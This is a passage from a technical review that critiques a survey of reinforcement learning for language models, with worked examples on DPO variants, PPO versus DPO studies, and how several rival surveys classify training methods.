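In the first example $\hat r_w$ is +0.2, so there is no penalty and the loss stays at 0.474. In the second it is −0.4, so with $\lambda$ set to 5 the penalty is 2. This lowers the expression from 0.5 to −1.5 and raises the loss to 1.70, well above its value before training.

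The survey overstates the penalty's effect when it says the penalty "ensures" that the preferred answer doesn't become less likely than under the reference model. If the rejected answer's log-probability falls by 29 instead of 9, the DPOP loss returns to 0.474 even though the preferred answer's log-probability is still down by 4. Cho and colleagues point out more generally that both DPO and DPOP reach their lowest loss when the rejected answer's probability is zero, almost regardless of the preferred answer's probability.

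Another common remedy is to add the SFT loss on the preferred answer. Cho and colleagues object that this term soon dominates the DPO term. It pushes the preferred answer's probability up at least ten times as hard as the DPO term does when $\beta$ is 0.1 and the SFT weight is 1, a common setting. This can pull the policy far from the reference model.

Their own method, Bounded-DPO, replaces the rejected answer's probability in the loss with a mixture of the policy's probability and the reference model's. With equal weights, the mixture can't fall below half the reference model's probability, so lowering the rejected answer's probability soon has little effect on the loss. They prove that, for a single preference pair, the preferred answer then keeps at least half its original probability if the loss falls at every step. Real training uses many pairs that affect one another, so the proof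 doesn't directly apply.

*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) also uses the name DPOP, but for a different method, which penalises an answer generated by the reference model.

### Variants that change the loss

SLiC-HF, which Google researchers published in the same month as DPO, also learns from pairs, but it uses a margin. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, give the full loss as:

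$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(0,\ \delta - \log\pi(y_w\mid x) + \log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big) - \lambda\log\pi(y_{\text{ref}}\mid x)$$

Their experiments set the margin $\delta$ to 1. If the preferred answer has a log-probability of −20 and the rejected one has −20.4, the first term is 0.6. When the gap is at least 1, this term is zero and no longer pushes the two log-probabilities apart. The second term is an SFT loss on a target answer $y_{\text{ref}}$, which keeps the policy close to the fine-tuned model without a second copy of that model in memory.

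The survey prints only the first term, which it correctly calls the calibration loss, and never mentions the second. Nothing in the printed formula keeps the policy near its starting point, so the policy could satisfy the margin by making both answers less likely, as in DPO.

Zhao and colleagues tested two versions on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained the direct version on existing human comparisons. For the sampling version, they generated eight summaries of each post with the fine-tuned model, then ranked them with an 11-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences to make new pairs. The ranking model rated the direct version's summaries above human-written references 83% of the time, compared with 86% for the sampling version and 45% for SFT alone. The direct version was less stable, and its summaries kept getting longer during training.

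People then compared summaries from the sampling version, which had 770 million parameters, with those from an earlier 6-billion-parameter model trained with PPO. They preferred SLiC-HF 66% of the time, but its summaries were slightly longer, and the two systems performed similarly when the researchers controlled for length. The better version used a trained ranking model, so it didn't avoid reward modelling altogether.

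If one answer wins every comparison in the data, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so training can push the policy ever further from the reference model. Identity preference optimization (IPO) addresses this with a squared error that is smallest at a gap of $1/(2\beta)$. With $\beta$ at 0.1, that gap is 5, the same as in both examples above, so IPO would stop there. But it wouldn't distinguish the rise of 2 from the fall of 4 either.

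Generalized preference optimization (GPO) treats such losses as one family whose members differ in the shape of the loss curve, which is logistic for DPO and a hinge for SLiC. The shape determines how strongly the loss keeps the policy close to the reference model. Token-level DPO (TDPO) adds KL constraints at each token to keep the policy's answers varied.

Two variants remove the reference model. One of them, ORPO, adds a penalty to the SFT loss based on each answer's odds, $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the answer's average probability per token, so one training run can replace both SFT and DPO. The survey has no entry for ORPO in Sections 7 or 8.

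It describes the second, CPO, as a combination of maximum likelihood and a preference loss, but cites a paper on "controllable preference optimization", which is about balancing several objectives. The description fits contrastive preference optimization, a different method with the same initials. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) also describes CPO as joint training on likelihood and a contrastive reward, so the survey's citation is almost certainly wrong.

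### Variants that change the strength or the reference

Ordinary DPO uses a fixed $\beta$, which determines how far the policy has to move to reach a given loss. β-DPO adjusts $\beta$ for each batch, lowering it when the two answers in a typical pair are close and raising it when they are far apart. It also keeps only the 80% of pairs in each batch that it estimates to be most informative.

Stepwise DPO (sDPO) divides the preference data into parts, trains on them one at a time, and uses the model from each step as the reference model for the next. The survey compares this to a curriculum, since developers can put the easier pairs first.

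### Variants that collect new answers

DPO trains on answers that may have come from quite different models. RSO instead tries to sample answers from the best policy $\pi^*$ in the derivation above. The fine-tuned model generates candidates, and a reward model scores them. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* explains that RSO then keeps each candidate with probability $e^{(r-r_{\max})/\beta}$. If the best candidate scores 2 and $\beta$ is 0.1, one that scores 1.9 has a 37% chance of being kept, and one that scores 1.5 has less than a 1% chance.

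Iterative DPO repeats a cycle in which the current policy generates answers, a person or model labels them, and DPO trains the policy on the new pairs. The self-rewarding models described earlier work this way, with the policy labeling its own answers.

SPPO, SPO and DNO treat training as a game in which a policy's answers are compared with other answers, often from the same policy. They don't need a single score for each answer, so they can handle cyclic preferences. SPPO increases the probability of answers that win most often against the policy's current answers. SPO uses an answer's share of wins as a reward for ordinary reinforcement learning. DNO ranks several answers from the policy, keeps pairs with a clear winner and trains on them with a loss like DPO's.

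The survey's accounts of two of these methods need correction:

- According to its SPPO entry, DPO computes the logarithm of $Z(x)$, which SPPO avoids. DPO never computes it, because it cancels.
- Its DNO entry describes self-play on the model's own outputs. The practical version of DNO in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* also ranks an answer from a teacher model alongside them, so some of the training signal may come from a stronger model.

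### Variants that don't need pairs

Users often give one answer a thumbs up or down without seeing an alternative. KTO learns from such labels, using ideas from prospect theory, an account of how people weigh gains and losses. DRO learns from a score for a single answer. It trains the policy together with a second function that estimates the expected reward, and minimises the squared difference between the observed reward and the reward implied by the policy and that function.

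Negative preference optimization (NPO) uses only unwanted answers and is meant for unlearning, in which developers try to remove particular content from a model. Its loss keeps the rejected half of DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)$$

The push against an answer weakens as the answer becomes less likely. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the push starts at 1, drops to 0.54 when the log-probability has fallen by 10, and drops to 0.01 when it has fallen by 50. This slows the collapse that can follow when training lowers probabilities without limit. D2O, another method in the survey's safety section, also starts from harmful answers, but contrasts them with new samples from the model so that the model can still write useful text.

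### Comparisons of PPO and DPO

The survey summarises two 2024 studies that compared DPO with PPO. It lists both under "Human Interpretability", along with IPO, iterative preference learning and a comparison of DPO variants, but none of the five entries is about making a model's decisions easier to understand. Section 6 has subsections titled "Human Interpretability" and "Safety", so Wang and colleagues may have reused its headings.

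The first study, *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), combined theory with tests on dialogue and code. According to the survey, it proved that every solution of PPO's objective also minimises the DPO loss, but that DPO also has solutions that PPO's objective excludes. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contains only a comparison in which A beats B. A policy that gives A 10%, B nothing and C, which the data doesn't cover, 90% minimises the DPO loss. PPO's KL penalty applies to answers that the policy generates, so if the reference model almost never generates C, this policy incurs a large penalty.

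The KL term is separate from the learned reward model. Wang and colleagues mistakenly say that the reward model introduces the term, and they credit the reward model with this protection.

In the experiments, PPO beat DPO on every benchmark. On CodeContest, a set of competitive programming problems, a 34-billion-parameter model trained with PPO solved 22.4%, submitting 10 programs chosen from 1,000 attempts. AlphaCode, an earlier 41-billion-parameter system from DeepMind, had solved 16.4%. PPO's results depended on settings including large batches, normalised advantages and a reference model slowly updated towards the policy. Code tests can give an exact reward, so the CodeContest result doesn't show how well PPO works with a learned reward model.

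The second study used learned reward models throughout. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, started from the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model and trained it with each method on the same five datasets, using at most 60,908 examples from each. They then tested the results on 11 benchmarks. The table gives PPO's score minus DPO's, in points:

| Preference data | Overall | Reasoning | Coding | Safety | Truthfulness |
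|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | +0.6 | 0.0 | +4.0 | +0.6 | −2.0 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | +1.2 | −1.0 | +0.5 | +12.1 | −2.7 |
| HH-RLHF | +0.1 | +1.0 | +1.7 | −0.6 | −2.0 |
| Nectar | +0.3 | +5.4 | +6.6 | −0.7 | −8.0 |
| UltraFeedback | +1.2 | +1.1 | +1.8 | −0.1 | +2.2 |
| Average | +0.7 | +1.3 | +2.9 | +2.3 | −2.5 |

With all five datasets, PPO scored slightly higher than DPO overall and was better at coding. Its advantage in safety comes almost entirely from Chatbot Arena, where both methods made the model much less safe. The survey calls the gains in reasoning and coding "significant performance improvements" and doesn't mention that DPO was better on truthfulness with four of the five datasets.

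Ivison and colleagues found that the choice of data mattered more than the choice of algorithm. When they trained with DPO on 14 datasets, the overall score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, and some datasets left the model below the 56.8 it scored with SFT alone. Increasing the size of PPO's reward model from 13 to 70 billion parameters raised accuracy on school mathematics problems from 53% to 58%, but the overall score only from 62.2 to 62.8.

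### Fixed data and fresh answers

PPO is also online and learns from answers the current policy has just generated, while ordinary DPO is offline and learns from a fixed set. Comparing PPO with DPO therefore tests a difference in loss and a difference in data source at once. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* separates the two by grouping iterative DPO with the online methods, even though it uses the DPO loss.

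Reviews from 2025 and 2026 mostly describe the offline version as more fragile. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that DPO may explore fewer kinds of answer than reinforcement learning, and that it can exploit answer length or learn from wrong labels. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) adds that direct methods may overfit their preference data. Neither review quantifies the disadvantage.

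*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) gives a more exact account of how the data limits the result. If $\pi_w$ is the distribution of chosen answers in the data and $\pi_l$ that of rejected ones, the DPO loss is at its minimum when

$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta$ at 0.1, the exponent is 10. An answer that appears 10% more often among the chosen answers than among the rejected ones gets a factor of $1.1^{10}$, or about 2.6, so small imbalances in a dataset can have large effects. An answer that appears in neither group has no defined ratio, and the loss gives no direct information about it. Online training can provide that information if the policy generates such an answer and the judge scores it correctly.

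## What the survey leaves out and how it compares with other surveys

Wang and colleagues say in their abstract that they will point out the deficiencies of current methods and suggest improvements. In the introduction, they place this discussion in Section 8, but that section is the analysis of DPO. In the conclusion that follows, they only hope that readers will address "the deficiencies of current RL-enhanced LLMs", without naming any.

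### Open problems

Readers can still collect open problems from Sections 6 and 8, which raise nearly every problem at the start of an entry on a paper that offers a remedy. The survey pairs overconfident reward models with uncertainty estimates, unexplained scores with ArmoRM, and preferred answers that lose probability with DPOP. This arrangement helps readers looking for a method, but it leaves out problems that have no named remedy and makes the others look more settled than they are.

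The introduction lists bias in human annotations among the challenges the survey covers, but none of Section 6's four subsections is about it. The closest material is the entry on quantile reward models, which Wang and colleagues recommend for noisy or conflicting labels.

Other surveys give an idea of what a fuller list would contain. Hao, Chen and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of Large Language Models*, have a section on limitations and side effects: the limits of what training can add, bias, hallucination, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and less varied answers. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models*, start from four unsettled matters:

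- whether verifiable rewards take a model beyond what it learned in pretraining;
- which techniques suit which stage of development;
- how to build good reward data and choose an algorithm;
- how to train efficiently at scale without destabilising the model.

The first of these is directly relevant to DeepSeek-R1, the prime example in the survey's abstract. The survey's entry on R1 reports the rise in R1-Zero's AIME scores but doesn't discuss how much of that ability the base model already had.

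### How the authors chose their papers

Wang and colleagues call their work a systematic review in the abstract, the introduction and the conclusion. In a systematic review, authors usually state where they searched, which search terms they used, when they stopped, and what rules they used to include or exclude papers, so that someone else can repeat the search. The survey gives none of this information, so readers can't tell whether the authors thought a missing method was unimportant or never came across it.

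Kong, Ramadan and colleagues (2025) did document their search in *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Fine-Tuning*. On 24 September 2025 they searched Scopus, a database of mostly peer-reviewed work, for computer science papers that mention language models and reinforcement learning in the title, abstract or keywords. They found 1,433 papers and narrowed the set in four steps.

1. They dropped 294 papers that mention the two subjects only as background, which left 1,139.
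2. They kept the 735 papers in which reinforcement learning improves a language model. They dropped 235 in which a language model helps to train another kind of agent, and 169 in which the two work side by side.
3. They dropped 421 applications, surveys, benchmarks and empirical analyses, which left 314.
4. They read the remaining papers in full and dropped another 84, which left 230.

Ten of the authors then took 23 papers each and answered a fixed list of questions about them. The language model Claude Sonnet 4 answered the same questions, and the main author settled any conflicts.

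By their second step alone, Kong and colleagues would have removed ELLM, Eureka, Text2Reward and two similar methods from Section 5 of the survey, because these methods train an agent other than the LLM.

Using a fixed list of questions also let Kong and colleagues report figures about the field as a whole. Roughly half of the 230 papers either don't give open access to their code, models or data, or rely on proprietary resources. Computing cost was the only limitation that appeared in all three of the domains into which they sort the field. Some of their other figures are less reliable, because they rated each paper's reproducibility, cost and human effort as high, medium or low, and only one person read each paper before the main author's check.

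Their classification leaves out DeepSeek's GRPO, an important method, probably because they searched only for journal and conference papers and DeepSeek introduced GRPO in a preprint. Readers can infer this because the search filters are public. The "GRPO" in one of their tables is group robust preference optimization, a different method related to DPO.

### Surveys that came first

Wang and colleagues justify their work by "the absence of a comprehensive survey", which they believe has limited progress. They don't compare their survey with any other, though several already existed in December 2024.

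*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper and coauthors, 2023) sorts the problems of RLHF into those of the human feedback, the reward model and the policy. It also separates problems that better methods could fix from those that may need something other than RLHF. The paper appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* with the journal's "Survey Certification", according to the reference list of *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026). Its content is close to the section that Wang and coauthors announce in their introduction, yet they don't cite it. Casper and coauthors wrote before most of the DPO variants existed, though.

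Kaufmann and coauthors' survey of RLHF, also from 2023, has the same disadvantage. According to Liu and colleagues, it has a section on datasets and benchmarks and mentions software libraries. Wang and coauthors' survey has no such section and doesn't cover software.

A third survey is the hardest to reconcile with the claim. In July 2024 Zhichao Wang and coauthors, mostly at Salesforce, posted *A Comprehensive Survey of LLM Alignment Techniques: RLHF, RLAIF, PPO, DPO and More*. The title names most of the topics that Shuhe Wang and coauthors reviewed five months later. Zhichao Wang and coauthors have since extended their survey to verifiable rewards and renamed it *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*. It now presents every method in the same notation and compares the details of each paper in an appendix. Its section on future directions has seven groups of topics, from convergence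 theory to the safety of rewards.

Section 3 of the survey by Shuhe Wang and coauthors describes how developers trained 20 named models, which none of these three surveys did when they first appeared. The section covered R1 and Kimi k1.5 within about a month of their release. So the claim holds only if "comprehensive" means that one text covers the basics, individual models and DPO.

Claims like this are common in surveys. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* opens by stating that no existing work compares the methods in technical detail. Liu and colleagues believe they are the first to cover the whole life cycle of a model comprehensively, and Hao and colleagues believe theirs is the first survey to analyse the field through the basic elements of reinforcement learning.

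### What later authors wrote about it

Liu and colleagues rate six earlier surveys on five points. Two of their rows have the label "Wang et al.", and only the reference numbers tell them apart: 169 is Shuhe Wang and coauthors, and 178 is Zhichao Wang and coauthors in the 2024 version. Their comments on three of the six are:

| | Kaufmann (2023) | Zhichao Wang (2024) | Shuhe Wang (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
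| Life cycle | Alignment only | Alignment only | Mainly alignment |
| Datasets and benchmarks | Dedicated section | Limited mention | Limited mention |
| Tools | Library support mentioned | Not covered | Not covered |
| Citations | Relatively early | Insufficiently updated | Covers early 2025 |
| Future directions | Brief analysis | Mentioned | Simpler discussion |

The last column is mostly accurate. "Mainly alignment" is fair, since the survey discusses training for reasoning mostly in a few entries on individual models. "Limited mention" understates the coverage a little, since the survey describes seven datasets and RewardBench, although it describes several of the datasets incorrectly. The tick beside the comment on future directions is generous, since the survey has no section on them.

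Liu and colleagues give their own survey a tick on all five points, but they chose the points, and the first is their survey's organising principle. Hao and colleagues do much the same. In their table of five earlier surveys, which doesn't include Wang and coauthors', they mark two as lacking a taxonomy based on the elements of reinforcement learning, which their own survey provides. Anyone writing a new survey has to show that the field needs it, and so has a reason to stress gaps in the old ones.

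The survey is weakest on accuracy, which is not one of the five points. Liu and colleagues also make mistakes. To show what reinforcement learning adds, they compare R1-Zero's 71.0% on AIME with DeepSeek-V3's 39.2%, a gain of 31.8 points. But R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which scored 15.6%, so the gain was 55.4 points. They also give o1's lead over GPT-4o on the same test as 70.2 points, but the scores they print differ by 69.9.

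Kong and colleagues call the survey (their reference 180) comprehensive in documenting leading models, but object that it "focuses on established systems rather than dissecting underlying methodological innovations". This describes Section 3 well but not Sections 5 to 8. Kong and colleagues' own tables of innovations include ArmoRM, GRM, Safe RLHF, rule-based rewards, RSO and SPPO, all of which have entries in the survey. They are right that the survey doesn't dissect the methods, since most of those entries are a paragraph or two long and derive nothing.

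They also mistakenly describe the survey's subject as mature, proprietary systems and give R1 as one of four examples. Wang and colleagues call R1 open-source, and developers have released the weights of at least 12 of the 20 models in their table.

### One training method in five classifications

Comparing RLHF with PPO to GRPO with a verifiable reward shows how differently these surveys divide the field. RLHF with PPO keeps four models in memory: the policy, the reward model, the reference model and the critic. GRPO with a verifiable reward replaces the critic with comparison within a group of answers, and the reward model with an automatic check. Developers can make either change without the other, since GRPO also works with a learned reward model and PPO can learn from unit tests. To handle this case well, a classification needs to cover both choices.

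| Survey | What it sorts by | Where GRPO with a verifiable reward belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Use of a reward model | Neither family; R1 has the label "RL through CoT" |
| Liu and colleagues | Stage of model development | The branch for verifiable rewards |
| Kong and colleagues | Main contribution of each paper | No entry; the nearest places are optimization algorithms and reward modeling |
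| Hao and colleagues | Stage of the training loop | GRPO under advantage estimation, the check under reward design |
| *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* | Parts of the update rule | Mainly response sampling and the gradient coefficient |

Wang and colleagues divide methods by only one of the two changes, the removal of the reward model, which they associate with DPO.

Liu and colleagues' taxonomy has the most obvious place for the case. It divides training into pretraining, alignment and verifiable rewards, and adds two branches for datasets and software. The training branches can overlap because pretraining and alignment are stages, while a verifiable reward is a kind of reward. GRPO with a reward model for helpfulness would fall under alignment, and R1 belongs in two branches because its last stage used both verifiable rewards and reward models.

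Kong and colleagues assign each paper to only one of three domains, with 80 under optimization algorithms, 61 under training frameworks and 89 under reward modeling. This scatters the work on verifiable rewards. For example, they class StepCoder, which learns from compiler feedback, as a training framework, and VeriSeek, which rewards code for valid syntax and structure, as reward modeling. A reader who wants all the work on verifiable rewards would have to search all three domains.

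Hao and colleagues separate the two changes. They divide the training loop into four stages (exploring actions, collecting answers, evaluating rewards and updating the model) and match each with a difficulty and a set of solutions. GRPO addresses the size of the models, because it removes the critic, and unit tests address the difficulty of judging answers. A later table lists the choices that individual systems made at each stage, so the combination appears there as a single row. The scheme fits DPO poorly, because the column for advantage estimation includes it even though it doesn't estimate advantages.

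Later surveys also cover successors to GRPO that appeared after this survey's last revision. One of them, Dr. GRPO, removes GRPO's division by the standard deviation and by the length of the answer. Rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1 then give advantages of +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5. Rewards of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 give only ±0.005, so small differences between scores stay small. RLOO, an older alternative, compares each answer with the average of the others. In the first example, a right answer gets 1 − 1/3 = 0.67 and a wrong one gets 0 − 2/3 = −0.67. These are the Dr. GRPO values multiplied by 4/3, and the factor is the same for any group of four answers. The two methods' advantages therefore differ only in scale, which isn't apparent from their separate rows in the table.

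*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* makes such comparisons easier by writing the update for each method in one form, which it takes from *DeepSeekMath*:

$$\text{update} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{c_1 g_1 + c_2 g_2 + \dots + c_T g_T}{T}\Big]$$

The average is over prompts and answers, and $T$ is the number of tokens in an answer. For each token $t$, $g_t$ is the gradient of the token's log-probability, the change in the policy's weights that would raise it fastest. The gradient coefficient $c_t$ sets how strongly training pushes the token's probability up or down. In SFT, $c_t$ is 1 for every token of the example answer. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains a model only on its own correct answers, so $c_t$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In GRPO, leaving aside the clipping and the KL penalty, $c_t$ is the advantage.

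Suppose a model writes four answers and the first and last are right. The coefficients are 1, 0, 0 and 1 for rejection sampling and +1, −1, −1 and +1 for GRPO, so GRPO also makes the wrong answers less likely. If all four are right, rejection sampling still reinforces every answer, while GRPO's coefficients are all 0. Neither method needs a reward model here, so dividing methods by reward model can't show this difference.

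### Surveys from 2026

*Large Language Model Post-Training*, from April 2026, also covers the whole field. It divides learning into off-policy and on-policy. Roughly, off-policy learning uses answers from another source, while on-policy learning uses answers generated by the current version of the model being trained. By this definition, GRPO is on-policy whatever the reward, and ordinary DPO is off-policy.

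Other surveys from 2026 cover narrower topics. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) is about how to generate rollouts, the answers a model produces during training, more efficiently. It cites a survey by Yu, Mou and coauthors on reinforcement learning with scarce data, published at the 2026 ACL conference. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (November 2026) covers the engineering work of running reinforcement learning training. It cites papers on moving updated weights between machines, balancing the load across them, and handling answers generated by an outdated version of the policy. The survey by Wang and coauthors has no section on any of these subjects.
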